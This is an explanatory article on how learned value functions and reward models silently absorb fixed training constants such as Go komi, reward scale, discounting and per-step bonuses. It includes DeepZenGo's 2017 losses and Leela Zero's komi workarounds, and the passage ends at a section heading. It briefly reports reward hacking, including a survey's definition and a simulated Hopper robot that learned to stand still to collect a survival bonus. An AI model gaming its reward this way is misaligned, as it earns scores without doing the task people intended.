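# Learned Value Functions That Silently Encode Fixed Assumptions About the Rules

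## What a learned value function is, and how it absorbs constants

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, or how likely a player is to win from it. A learned value function is usually a neural network trained on the results of many past games or trial runs. Go programs use one to compare positions, and robot controllers to compare movements. Developers of language models use a similar function, the reward model, to score answers.

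Value functions and reward models are both evaluators, meaning learned functions that score a situation or an answer. An evaluator learns its scores from what happened in training, much of which depended on things that nobody varied, such as the rule for counting points, the length of an episode, the weight of a robot's arm or the strength of the opponent. A background constant is a feature of the training setup that never varied and was not an input to the evaluator. It still affects every score, and if someone later changes it, the evaluator keeps producing plausible scores that are right for the old setup.

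### Rewards, returns and values

The standard vocabulary is small, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets most of it out. An agent acts on an environment in steps. At each step the agent is in some state (a board position, say, or a set of joint angles), takes an action, receives a reward in the form of a single number, and arrives in a new state. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step or outcome, and so it defines the task. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

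G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, where γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes the return, which is the reward an agent actually collects in one run, from the value function, which predicts the return to expect from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. Two runs from the same state can have very different returns, and the state's value is the average over possible runs under that policy.

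A reward function for chess can be as short as "1 for a win, 0 otherwise", and anyone who can recognise checkmate can apply it. A value function for chess has to assign a number to an unfinished middle game, and that number depends on everything that might happen next. A programmer can change the reward function by editing a line of code, but the value function won't reflect the change until it is trained further.

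A reward model is a network trained on judgements, usually human or AI preferences, to score a language model's answers. Despite its name, it is not quite a reward function, and it is not quite a value function either. It imitates the judges and stands in for a reward function that nobody managed to write down. In the most common design, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that a reward model rates a whole answer, while a value function estimates how much reward remains from a given point. Lambert adds that the boundaries are not always clean, because some reward models produce a prediction at every word fragment, much as a value function does.

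### Where the constants go

Let c stand for all the background constants. The true value of a state s is then V(s; c), where the semicolon marks c as a setting of the world rather than part of the state. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) formalizes this idea. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent acting step by step, by letting the dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden static parameter called the context. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. Later work such as *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the context an explicit input to the value function, written V(s, c).

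Suppose all training took place at one setting, c₀. The simplest way to fit an evaluator is to record each state with the return that followed it, then adjust the network to minimize the squared error between its output f(s) and that return. The error is smallest when f(s) is the average return from s, and because every return arose under c₀, that average is V(s; c₀). Bootstrapping, the more common method, trains the estimate for a state towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. Those rewards and transitions also come from c₀, so the estimates settle around the same function. Both methods therefore approximate V(s; c) only at c = c₀.

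The network's only input is s, so changing c from c₀ to another setting c₁ leaves f(s) unchanged for every state.

To fix this, the evaluator needs both an input for c and training on several values of c. If the input were 0.25 in every training example, a network could fit the data while ignoring it or using it in a way that fails at 1.5. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, call generalisation from a few contexts impossible without added structure or prior knowledge.

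### A worked example

An agent stands at a fork. In one direction, 2 steps away, is a goal that pays 4. In the other direction, 8 steps away, is a goal that pays 10. Every step costs c, there is no discounting, and the agent has to finish at one goal or the other. For a fixed path,

V = payoff − c × steps

so the near goal is worth 4 − 2c and the far goal 10 − 8c.

| Step cost c | Near goal, true value | Far goal, true value | Better choice | Output of an evaluator trained at c = 0.25 (near, far) |
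|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 8 | far | 3.5, 8 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4 | far | 3.5, 8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −2 | near | 3.5, 8 |

The two goals are equally good when the step cost c is 1. The far goal is better when c is lower, and the near goal is better when c is higher. An evaluator trained at c = 0.25 and then frozen still returns 8 for the far goal when c is 1.5, even though the trip now has a net value of −2.

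Knowing the new step cost is not enough to correct the score. The correction is to subtract (1.5 − 0.25) × steps, but training has added payoff and cost into a single number, from which the number of steps can't be recovered. An output of 8 could come from a payoff of 10 at a distance of 8 steps or a payoff of 8.5 at a distance of 2. At c = 1.5, the first trip is worth −2 and the second 5.5.

The same fusion occurs in values learned by a real agent. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 and a penalty of 1 for each move. The squares next to the goals ended up with values of 49 and 19. It is impossible to tell from the 49 alone whether the goal is worth 50 and the move carries a penalty of 1, or the goal is worth 49 and the move carries no penalty.

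If the trainers had varied the step cost but still left it out of the input, the evaluator would have learned averages. With half of the runs at 0.25 and half at 1.5, and the agent trying both paths equally often at each cost, it would have learned 2.25 for the near goal and 3 for the far one, which are wrong at both settings. When the input does not distinguish two settings, the evaluator has to give the same number for both, and that number is off by at least half the gap between the two true values in at least one of them. For the far goal the gap is 10, so any single number is off by at least 5 at one of the settings. The evaluator trained only at 0.25 has no error at that cost and an error of 10 at 1.5.

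### Why the failure is silent

A silent failure is an error that goes unnoticed because the output stays in its normal range and most decisions still look right. A change in a background constant tends to cause silent failures for three reasons.

The inputs look familiar because the fork, the paths and the goals are all where they were. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, uses small grid worlds with this property. For example, a door that used to open with the yellow key now opens only with the blue one, or lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on. The agent cannot observe the change directly and discovers it only by encountering its effects. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs therefore cannot detect the rule change when it happens.

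The outputs also stay within the range seen in training, so checking the range wouldn't reveal the error. The evaluator outputs 8, which was an ordinary score in training. The correct value, −2, would have looked odd, but the evaluator never produces it. Checking the range doesn't help with an evaluator that outputs a chance of winning either, since every output lies between 0 and 1 under any rules.

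The least obvious reason the error goes unnoticed is that most rankings stay the same. At c = 0.75 the evaluator overstates the value of the far goal by 4 and the near goal by 1, but the agent still goes the right way. Even at c = 1.5 the damage is hard to see, because the agent makes only one wrong choice, at the fork. After one step towards the far goal, carrying on and turning back are each worth −0.5, and after that carrying on is better. An observer therefore sees the agent reach a goal in eight moves, seven of them defensible. The agent earns 3 points less than it would have by choosing the near goal, but the observer would notice this only by adding up the rewards.

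Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, adopt the working hypothesis that after a small change in the environment's dynamics, good actions mostly stay good and bad ones do not suddenly become promising. They also prove a bound on how far the values can move, but they acknowledge that it is loose. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1 in size, the bound for a shift of 0.02 in the transition probabilities is 198, and no two values can differ by more than 200 under any dynamics. Chapman and colleagues prove a bound that is easier to use where only the rewards change. If no reward moves by more than δ, no value moves by more than δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at the same discount. Neither result guarantees that the ranking holds. It is reasonable to expect most rankings to survive small changes, but this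 expectation fails wherever two options were close or differ a lot in their exposure to c, as 2 steps and 8 steps do.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that helps separate harmless changes from harmful ones. A set of contexts is overlapping if a single policy that does not see the context can do nearly as well as possible in all of them, and non-overlapping if every such policy must do clearly worse than the best in at least one. The paper applies this test to changes in dynamics, but it also works for the step cost. Costs of 0.25 and 0.75 overlap because going to the far goal is right at both. Costs of 0.25 and 1.5 are non-overlapping because always choosing the far goal loses 3 points at the higher cost, and always choosing the near one loses 4.5 at the lower. The best compromise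 goes to the far goal 60% of the time and loses 1.8 points on average at either cost.

In the example, the temporal-difference error does change as soon as the cost changes. This error is the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It was zero on every step in training and is −1.25 on every step at the new cost. However, a program that has stopped learning would not normally need to compute it.

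### The kinds of constant

Researchers commonly sort changes between training and use into two groups. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "task generalisation" when only the reward function changes and "dynamics generalisation" when only the dynamics change. A finer list is more practical for evaluators because each constant affects the score in a different way.

| Constant | What it settles inside the score | A change that can leave the inputs as they were |
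|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | which final positions count as wins | a new points handicap |
| Reward scale | the unit of every value | all rewards doubled |
| Discount | how much late rewards count | a task that needs longer planning |
| Time limit | how much reward can still arrive | half the time to finish |
| Dynamics | which states follow which actions | a heavier load, a more slippery floor |
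| Assumed player | who makes the remaining moves | a stronger opponent, a weaker partner |
| Grading criteria | which answers the judges preferred | new guidelines that favour short answers |

The best-known failure involving the scoring rule is a defeat of the Go program DeepZenGo. It involved komi, the points given to White to make up for Black's first move. Murphy interprets the discount γ as an assumption about the world, that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. Under that interpretation, a robot that acts every tenth of a second with a discount of 0.95 plans as if it will run for about two seconds on average.

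The assumed player is easy to miss because the usual notation omits it. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the current policy, π, determines a state's expected value, so the careful notation is V^π(s). The same board position may be worth a lot to a strong player and little to a weak one. Grading criteria are the hardest of the seven to write down as a c. They exist as the judges' instructions and habits, and a reward model trained on the results takes only the prompt and the answer as inputs.

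Two other failures of learned evaluators look similar but have different causes. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports both as explanations of reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores through behaviour that nobody wanted. In the first, the rules are the same as in training, but the evaluator has to extrapolate to a kind of state it never trained on. The second is a reward that already favoured the wrong behaviour during training, so the scores are misleading even if nothing changes afterwards.

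## Komi in Go: a fixed scoring rule inside the value network

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, and White receives points, called komi, as compensation. Komi is an unusually clear example of a background constant because it is a single number and anyone can work out which finished games it decides. *Go Rule Dialects*, a guide to variations in the rules, recommends a komi of 4.5 to 7.5 for players of equal strength. The half point prevents ties.

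### Area scoring and territory scoring

Chinese rules use area scoring, in which players count their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones surround. Japanese rules use territory scoring, in which players count the empty points they surround plus the stones they have captured. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives the customary komi as 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules.

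Area and territory scoring usually differ by at most one point. Each stone a player places raises their area score by one point relative to their territory score, because a stone that stays on the board earns a point by area and nothing by territory, while a captured stone earns nothing by area and loses its owner a point by territory. Black starts and the players alternate, so if nobody passes early, Black's area lead is one point more than the territory lead when Black places the last stone, and equal to it when White does.

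Black's area lead is also nearly always an odd number. The board has 361 points, so if every point belongs to one player or the other, the two totals differ by an odd number. The exception is a seki, a standoff in which neither side can fill the shared empty points without losing its own stones. If the number of shared points is odd, the lead is even. Wu and colleagues found this in only 1.5% of their program's games against itself.

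The table applies both sets of rules to the close results, leaving out seki.

| Black's area lead | Who places the last stone | Black's territory lead | Winner, Chinese rules, komi 7.5 | Winner, Japanese rules, komi 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Black | 4 | White by 2.5 | White by 2.5 |
| 5 | White | 5 | White by 2.5 | White by 1.5 |
| 7 | Black | 6 | White by 0.5 | White by 0.5 |
| 7 | White | 7 | White by 0.5 | Black by 0.5 |
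| 9 | Black | 8 | Black by 1.5 | Black by 1.5 |
| 9 | White | 9 | Black by 1.5 | Black by 2.5 |

The winner changes in only one row, where Black leads by 7 and White placed the last stone. A contributor to the forum discussion *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming* gives the same rule of thumb, that a Chinese komi of 7.5 amounts to a Japanese komi of 6.5 or 7.5, depending on who takes the last neutral point.

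A program that evaluates by Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5 treats that row as a win for White. If the game is actually scored by Japanese rules, the program can settle for a losing result when it plays White. When it plays Black, it treats a narrow win as a loss and may take needless risks.

### Why developers trained at 7.5 only

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, set the pattern that other developers followed. One of its networks played millions of games against itself, and DeepMind trained a value network to predict the winner from positions in those games. The value network's inputs described the position and whose turn it was. Komi affected only the training labels, because DeepMind scored each game with a komi of 7.5 to determine the winner. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepMind chose 7.5 to match the komi used in most computer Go competitions.

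Area scoring also makes automatic training much easier. Lightvector explains in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?* that a program can play on until it has captured every dead stone without affecting the result, so a computer can score the game without judging which groups would survive. Under territory scoring, a player who fills in their own territory loses those points, so playing on can change the score. As of late 2017, lightvector knew of no major project that had trained a Go network under territory scoring.

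During a game, a program of this type uses tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the positions it reaches. The original AlphaGo scored each position in two ways. One was the value network's estimate, v. The other was a playout, a fast and fairly crude continuation of the game to its end, whose result r depends on whatever komi the operator has set. The program then combined them:

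w = (1 − λ)r + λv

AlphaGo set the weight λ to 0.5. If the operator changes the komi from 7.5 to 6.5, r responds and v doesn't.

### DeepZenGo against Mi Yuting

DeepZenGo was a Japanese program by Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato. On 21 March 2017 it played Mi Yuting, one of China's strongest professionals, in the opening round of the World Go Championship in Osaka. American Go E-Journal reported the day's results in *Park Jeong Hwan 9P and Mi Yuting 9P win first round* (2017). The game used Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. Nihon Ki-in's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016) specifies the same rules and komi for DeepZenGo's three games against a Japanese champion the previous November.

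The broadcast showed the program's estimate of its own chances. During play, pookpooi (2016) posted the figures of 84% for DeepZenGo and 16% for Mi in *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017*, a forum thread that ran into the following March. DeepZenGo lost. Morawiecki (2017) reported in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, that the 84% had appeared in the endgame, when the program was already fairly clearly behind by 2 or 3 points.

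Kato replied on the list the same day. He wrote that the value network had learned from games under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, and that using it under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5 would cause "some error in close games". The team had known about the problem but thought it so unlikely to matter that they postponed the correction, which was "not so easy".

The replies to Morawiecki show why this was hard. One programmer asked why the team couldn't rescore its existing games with a different komi. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, another Go programmer, answered that a player half a point behind should choose different moves from one half a point ahead. Komi therefore affects the moves in the training games as well as the labels, and rescoring corrects only the labels. Pascutto also doubted that a program choosing moves by network alone would pass at exactly the right time under Japanese rules,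 which can matter in a game this close. Generating new games was slow. With four graphics cards, Wu and colleagues needed about three weeks to produce 30 million games and another two to train each network.

### How much of the defeat the mismatch explains

Kato's diagnosis can be right only if DeepZenGo was playing White, because a network trained at 7.5 komi credits White with a point too many. The results page *World Go Championship 2017* confirms that it was. If it had been playing Black, the mismatch would have made its estimate too low.

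The size of the error is harder to reconcile with the rules mismatch, which can make a half-point loss look like a half-point win but can't do the same for a loss by 2.5. With a komi of 6.5, the only possible margin between 2 and 3 points is 2.5. If Black was heading for a win by 2.5 under Japanese rules, Black's lead before komi was 9 points by both territory and area. That lead still wins by 1.5 under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, so a network whose only fault was the wrong rules would have favoured Mi.

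A seki could make the difference larger, because Japanese rules give no points for surrounded spaces in a seki and Chinese rules do. The forum discussion *A mysterious corner* describes a seki worth 2 more points to White under Chinese rules. Kato's explanation of the Mi game mentions no such seki.

The 84% is also too high for the mismatch alone to explain. Suppose the game was heading for the one result where the two komi values give different winners. Near the end, an accurate network trained at 7.5 would have given White almost 100%, while accurate playouts at 6.5 would have given White almost nothing. With equal weights, the combined figure would have been about 50%. For it to reach 84% with those weights, the playouts would have had to give White at least 68%. Bill Spight, replying to lightvector, recalled without checking that the program did score its playouts at 6.5. If so, either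 the playouts were also wrong about the position or DeepZenGo gave its network much more weight than AlphaGo did.

A missed tactical move would explain both the high percentage and a deficit of several points. In *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017*, Bohdan reported that Leela, another Go program, failed to find a clever move at F19 even after 500,000 playouts, and wondered whether DeepZenGo had missed it too. However, the post does not name the game.

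DeepZenGo may still have lost points earlier because of the mismatch. A program that maximizes its chance of winning treats a 10-point win and a half-point win as equal, so it often gives points away when ahead. Under the wrong komi, this moves the game towards the margin where the rules give different winners. Ingo Althöfer described a related effect on the mailing list. In experiments with special games in which each player counted by different rules, playout-based search "rather often" produced results that both players counted as wins.

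DeepZenGo resigned after 283 moves, so there is no final count to settle the question. The mismatch was real and its effect was in the direction needed to help explain the loss, but it accounts for one point at most unless there was a seki. If Morawiecki reported the margin accurately, something else was also wrong.

The next day, DeepZenGo played White again, against Park Junghwan of Korea. The team had set the komi to 5.5, and Kato thought this worked. The program still made several strange endgame moves and resigned after 347 moves. Morawiecki suspected the komi again, but Kato attributed the loss to a misread local position. The program had treated three black stones as dead although White could not capture them. The value network had then evaluated a group of doomed white stones as alive in a seki.

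When Kato tested the position with two minutes of thinking time, the program always chose a normal move instead of the strange 234th move it had played in the game. Kato thought the much larger search during the game might have reached the misjudged seki and steered towards it. Misjudging the seki is a mistake about which stones live, so changing the komi wouldn't correct it.

A later online game fits the idea of a rules mismatch better. In October 2017, johnsmith noted in *DeepZenGo thread* that DeepZenGo normally resigned when it was losing, but had just played a game to the end and lost by half a point under Japanese rules. The game contained a seki, and the program would have won under Chinese rules. A program evaluating by Chinese rules would therefore be expected not to resign. However, another forum member suspected that the team had installed a new version that day, so a bug is also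 possible.

### Scoring the playouts at 5.5

Wu and colleagues describe the repair as scoring the playouts with a komi of 5.5 and leaving the network, trained at 7.5, unchanged. The program should then behave as if the komi were 6.5, the average of the two.

But the program averages chances of winning, not komi. The repair therefore works only if Black's chance falls by the same amount from komi 5.5 to 6.5 as from 6.5 to 7.5, and if playouts respond to komi as strongly as the network does. Wu and colleagues trained a network with a separate output for each komi, which is one way to separate the rules from evaluation. They list its outputs for a position from an online game.

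| Komi | Black's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.512 |
| 4.5 | 0.511 |
| 5.5 | 0.424 |
| 6.5 | 0.424 |
| 7.5 | 0.340 |
| 8.5 | 0.339 |

The chances come in pairs because area leads are nearly always odd. Black almost never leads by exactly 6, so in practice Black needs a lead of at least 7 at a komi of 5.5 or 6.5, and at least 9 at 7.5 or 8.5. Detlef Schmicker, another programmer on the mailing list, had already built this into the program oakfoam by using the same komi input for games at 5.5 and 6.5.

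These outputs can stand in for playout results to give a rough check of the repair. The correct chance of winning at a komi of 6.5 is 0.424. Without the repair, the program averages 0.424 from the playouts with 0.340 from the network and gets 0.382. With the repair, it uses the playout figure at 5.5, which is also 0.424, so the average is still 0.382. The playouts would have to use 4.5 to bring the average to 0.426, which is close to the correct value.

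So under area scoring the repair has almost no effect in this position. It could have more if DeepZenGo scored its playouts by territory, where a lead of 6 is common, but it would probably still correct too little. When Wu and colleagues varied the komi on an empty board, the playout win rate changed less than the network's, so a one-point adjustment to the playouts would not cancel a one-point error in the network.

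There is another possible reason for choosing 5.5. A contributor to *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10* (2017) remembered DeepZenGo's developers saying that, for Japanese rules, they set an internal komi to make the program aim for a board score that wins in every case. For White, this means holding Black's area lead to 5. Playouts scored at 5.5 reward this, but playouts scored at 6.5 reward it equally, and neither setting changes the network's half of the score. Kato's favourable impression came from one game, which the program lost for another reason.

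### How often the wrong komi changes the result

Wu and colleagues also counted how often a komi of 7.5 would reverse the result of a game played at a different komi. They used games from KGS, an online Go server, in which at least one player was ranked 6 dan or higher, a strong amateur level. At a komi of 6.5, only Black wins by half a point would reverse, and these made up 0.78% of games. At a komi of 0.5, Black wins by 0.5 to 6.5 points would reverse, and these made up 5.33% of games. That range contains seven possible margins, so each accounts for about 0.76% of games on average, close to the 0.78% at a komi of 6.5.

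These figures support Kato's view that the problem would seldom matter, but they may understate the risk for a program. A game that ends in resignation has no final margin, so a defeat like DeepZenGo's would not appear among the reversals. The players were also human, and humans have no particular tendency to let a comfortable lead shrink to half a point.

To measure the effect on play, Wu and colleagues collected 2,630 games with a komi of 6.5 that had ended in a half-point win for Black. They went back ten positions from the end of each game and let two versions of their program finish it, at one second per move. The versions shared a network, but one used its output for 6.5 and the other its output for 7.5. They repeated each game with the colours exchanged. The version using the correct output, 6.5, won 51.52% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.22 percentage points.

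The advantage is small even though komi had decided the human result of every game in the sample. If the wrong output did no harm in other games, an advantage of 1.52 percentage points in 0.78% of games would add about one win in every 8,400 games.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small effect. First, the human players had often made mistakes in the last ten moves, so many of the positions were not really heading for a half-point result when the programs took over. Second, both versions still used playouts, which followed the true komi of 6.5.

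Suppose Black is to move and can finish with a lead of 7, but only by choosing the right move. With a komi of 7.5, even that move loses, so the network's output is near zero for every move and doesn't help choose between them. Playouts with a komi of 6.5 return a win after the right move and a loss after the others. The average of the network's output and the playout result is therefore about 0.5 for the right move and 0 for the rest, so the program chooses correctly even though 0.5 is a poor estimate of a won game. If White is to move and can hold Black to a lead of 5, the network's output is nearly 100% for White whichever move White plays, and the playouts again separate the good move from the bad ones.

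The protection depends on accurate playouts, and it covers the choice of move much more than the displayed chance of winning. Anyone judging the program by its moves would have had little reason to suspect the network.

The error grows as the komi moves further from 7.5. In the games at 0.5, the output for the true komi was more accurate after about move 150 than the output of a network trained only at 7.5. Earlier in the game it was less accurate, mainly because White was often the stronger player and neither network accounted for this.

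*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018), which describes a small-board Go program trained for many values of komi, states that programs trained at 7.5 "cannot be used with komi 6.5". That is too strong for programs with playouts, since most of them did play at 6.5 and the measured disadvantage was small. The claim is more plausible for later programs that rely on the network alone, but the 2,630-game test included none of them.

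### Leela Zero's fractional inputs

Leela Zero is an open-source program trained on games from volunteers' computers. Its search averages the value network's estimates over the positions it reaches and uses no playouts, which could be scored with a different komi. Its developers trained it only with a komi of 7.5, but users found a way to imitate other values.

The network receives the stones as the current player's and the opponent's, rather than as black and white, together with two inputs that mark which colour is to move. One is 1 and the other 0 when Black is to move, and the values swap when White is. In training, White always received 7.5 points from Black, so the colour inputs also indicated whether the current player was receiving or giving komi.

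Users exploited this by setting the inputs to fractions. Inputs halfway between the two settings should imitate a komi of 0. If the scale were linear, White's inputs for a komi of 6.5 would be about 0.93 and 0.07. But the network had trained only on the two original settings, so its training did not determine its outputs in between.

*Experimental LeelaZero* describes Uberdude's 2018 test of a modified Leela Zero, in which network 153 gave Black a 60% chance of winning from an empty board at a komi of 0. *Komi in the AI age*, by golem7, reports that Leela gave White about 53.5% at the usual komi of 7.5, which leaves Black about 46.5%. If the two networks are comparable, removing komi raised Black's chance by about 13.5 points. The network with separate outputs that Wu and colleagues trained showed a similar change, giving Black about 50% at 7.5 and 63% at 0.5. Under area scoring, komi values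 of 0 and 0.5 are almost equivalent, since Black needs a lead of at least 1 to win in both cases.

Uberdude also used the modified program to analyse a famous nineteenth-century game played without komi. The program rated a well-known opening error as a loss of about 5 percentage points, in agreement with human opinion. These results suggest that at least one network gave sensible values halfway between its training settings.

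According to one forum account, the smaller Leela Zero networks tended to behave reasonably at fractional settings, while some of the later, larger ones gave complete nonsense. The writer was recalling what others had found, and guessed that larger networks have more freedom to fit the two training settings without behaving smoothly between them. The account includes no win rates, and there seems to be no published comparison of networks of different sizes.

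The closest thing to a concrete example is a game that another player posted in the thread Uberdude started. An account that the player believed was running the modified program had made moves that looked like a beginner's. The post doesn't name the network or show that the program was using fractional inputs, so it provides little evidence about whether size was the cause.

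## Reward scale, discounting and time limits

Every reinforcement-learning task has a unit of reward and a rule for how much later rewards count. Most training runs also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Developers often choose all three for convenience, and a value function encodes them just as DeepZenGo's network encoded a komi of 7.5.

### Multiplying every reward

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a positive number μ. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so every return grows by the same factor, and so does every average of returns:

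V_new(s) = μ × V_old(s)

The best action has the highest expected return, and multiplying every action's expected return by the same positive number does not change which is highest. An agent that only ranks actions can therefore keep using the old value function.

Errors arise when a program combines the old values with a quantity in different units, and looking one step ahead is enough to cause them. Suppose an agent can collect 6 now and stop, or collect nothing and move to a state worth 10, with a discount of 0.9. Moving is better, since it is worth 9. If all rewards double, moving is worth 18 and stopping is worth 12, but a program that reads the new rewards and keeps the old value function compares 9 with 12 and stops.

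### Exploration in tree search

A tree search has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has barely tried. A common method, UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees), picks the move with the largest value of

Q + λ √(ln n / N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, n is the number of tries for all moves in the position, and λ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected moves. Multiplying all rewards by μ multiplies Q and leaves the bonus alone, which has the same effect on the choice as dividing λ by μ.

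Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times with an average of 0.6 and move B 20 times with an average of 0.5. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.84 for A and 0.98 for B, so the search tries B next. If the rewards are 100 times larger, the totals are 60.24 and 50.48. As long as A keeps its average, the search won't try B again until n passes e²⁰⁰⁰. If the rewards are 100 times smaller, the averages hardly matter and the search spreads its tries almost evenly.

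Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, tested UCT on board games and planning problems whose scores ranged from one digit to four. The best single exploration constant across all of them was 16. In Numbers Race, a game with a result of 1, 0 or −1, UCT averaged 0.97 with a constant tuned to the game and −0.62 with 16. In Manufacturer, a planning problem with returns below −1,000, it averaged −1,106 with a tuned constant and −1,802 with 16. A constant of 16 was presumably far too large for Numbers Race and too small for Manufacturer.

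Their replacement sets λ to twice the standard deviation of all the Q values in the tree, so λ grows and shrinks with the rewards. It scored 40% higher on average than the fixed λ of 16. When they tuned both methods for each task, the advantage fell to 4%, so most of the gain seems to come from matching λ to the scale of the rewards.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, didn't have to handle different reward scales because its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its successor MuZero also plays Atari video games, where scores can be any size. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that the search formula needs values between 0 and 1, so MuZero rescales them using the lowest and highest values found so far in the search tree.

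*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) points out a weakness in this rescaling. If every value in the tree lies between 0 and 0.0001, rescaling turns 0.00001 and 0.00005 into 0.1 and 0.5, and the search treats a negligible difference as a large one. To prevent this, the paper sets a minimum for the divisor. But that minimum is a fixed amount of reward, so the search depends on the reward scale again whenever the minimum applies.

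The reward scale also determines what a default value of 0 means. If a search assigns 0 to untried moves, it treats them as certain losses on a scale from 0 to 1 and as even games on a scale from −1 to 1. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David Wu, 2019) notes that DeepMind's papers left AlphaZero's scale unclear. Other programmers learned only much later, from a researcher's forum post, that AlphaZero counts untried moves as losses.

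### Entropy bonuses and reference models

Some training methods reward an agent for varying its choices. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for robot control, maximizes the sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of the policy (how random its choices are), and the temperature α sets the weight on entropy. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

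*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) points out that the scale of the rewards affects the best policy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but not in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a one-step choice between actions worth 1 and 0, with the temperature α set to 1, the best policy picks the better action 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%, and multiplying the original rewards by ten raises it to more than 99.99%.

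The bonus also becomes part of the value. Suppose a task's reward is always zero, two actions are available at every step, α = 0.2 and the discount is 0.99. The best policy chooses each action with equal probability, which gives a bonus of 0.2 × ln 2 at every step. Every state then has a value of 13.9, even though the expected reward is zero.

Haarnoja and colleagues added a procedure that adjusts α during training to keep the entropy near a target, so that α rises and falls with the rewards. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses this procedure to train an underwater vehicle to follow pipelines, but does not let α fall below 0.018. This floor is in units of reward, so if all the rewards were divided by a large enough number, it would keep the policy more random than the target requires.

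Developers of language models often use a related penalty. They subtract an amount for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving some probability from one answer to another would raise the total. Solving for π gives

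π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The trained model's probabilities depend on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives B 23% of the time. This rises to 45% if the scores double, and to 86% if they double again. A developer who swaps in a new reward model with the same rankings but a wider spread of scores therefore lets the language model move further from the reference, even with β unchanged. Adding the same number to every score has no effect, because it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

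### Adding a constant to every step

If a developer adds a constant k to the reward at every step, the undiscounted return of a T-step episode changes by kT. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, as Schmöcker and colleagues note. If the agent can affect the length, a positive k rewards it for continuing and a negative k penalizes it, like the step penalty at the fork described earlier.

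Suppose an agent can earn a total reward of 10 by finishing in 5 steps or 4 by finishing in 20. The short route is better by 6. Adding 0.5 to the reward for each step changes the totals to 12.5 and 14, so the long route now has the higher total. The better route changes when the added reward passes 0.4 per step.

Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward plus a bonus for staying upright. When they trained an agent without discounting and without telling it how much time remained, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

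Episode length can also distort experiments on learned rewards. If a learned reward is positive everywhere, an agent collects more reward by prolonging the episode. If the task is to last longer, the agent would then look successful even if the reward had captured nothing useful. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, describes variable episode endings as an information side-channel and includes a request that researchers disclose their use.

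A constant can also slow learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes an Atari game with large negative rewards at every step. Networks normally start with values near zero, so in this game the average value could take 500 million frames to become accurate.

### Clipping and rescaling in Atari agents

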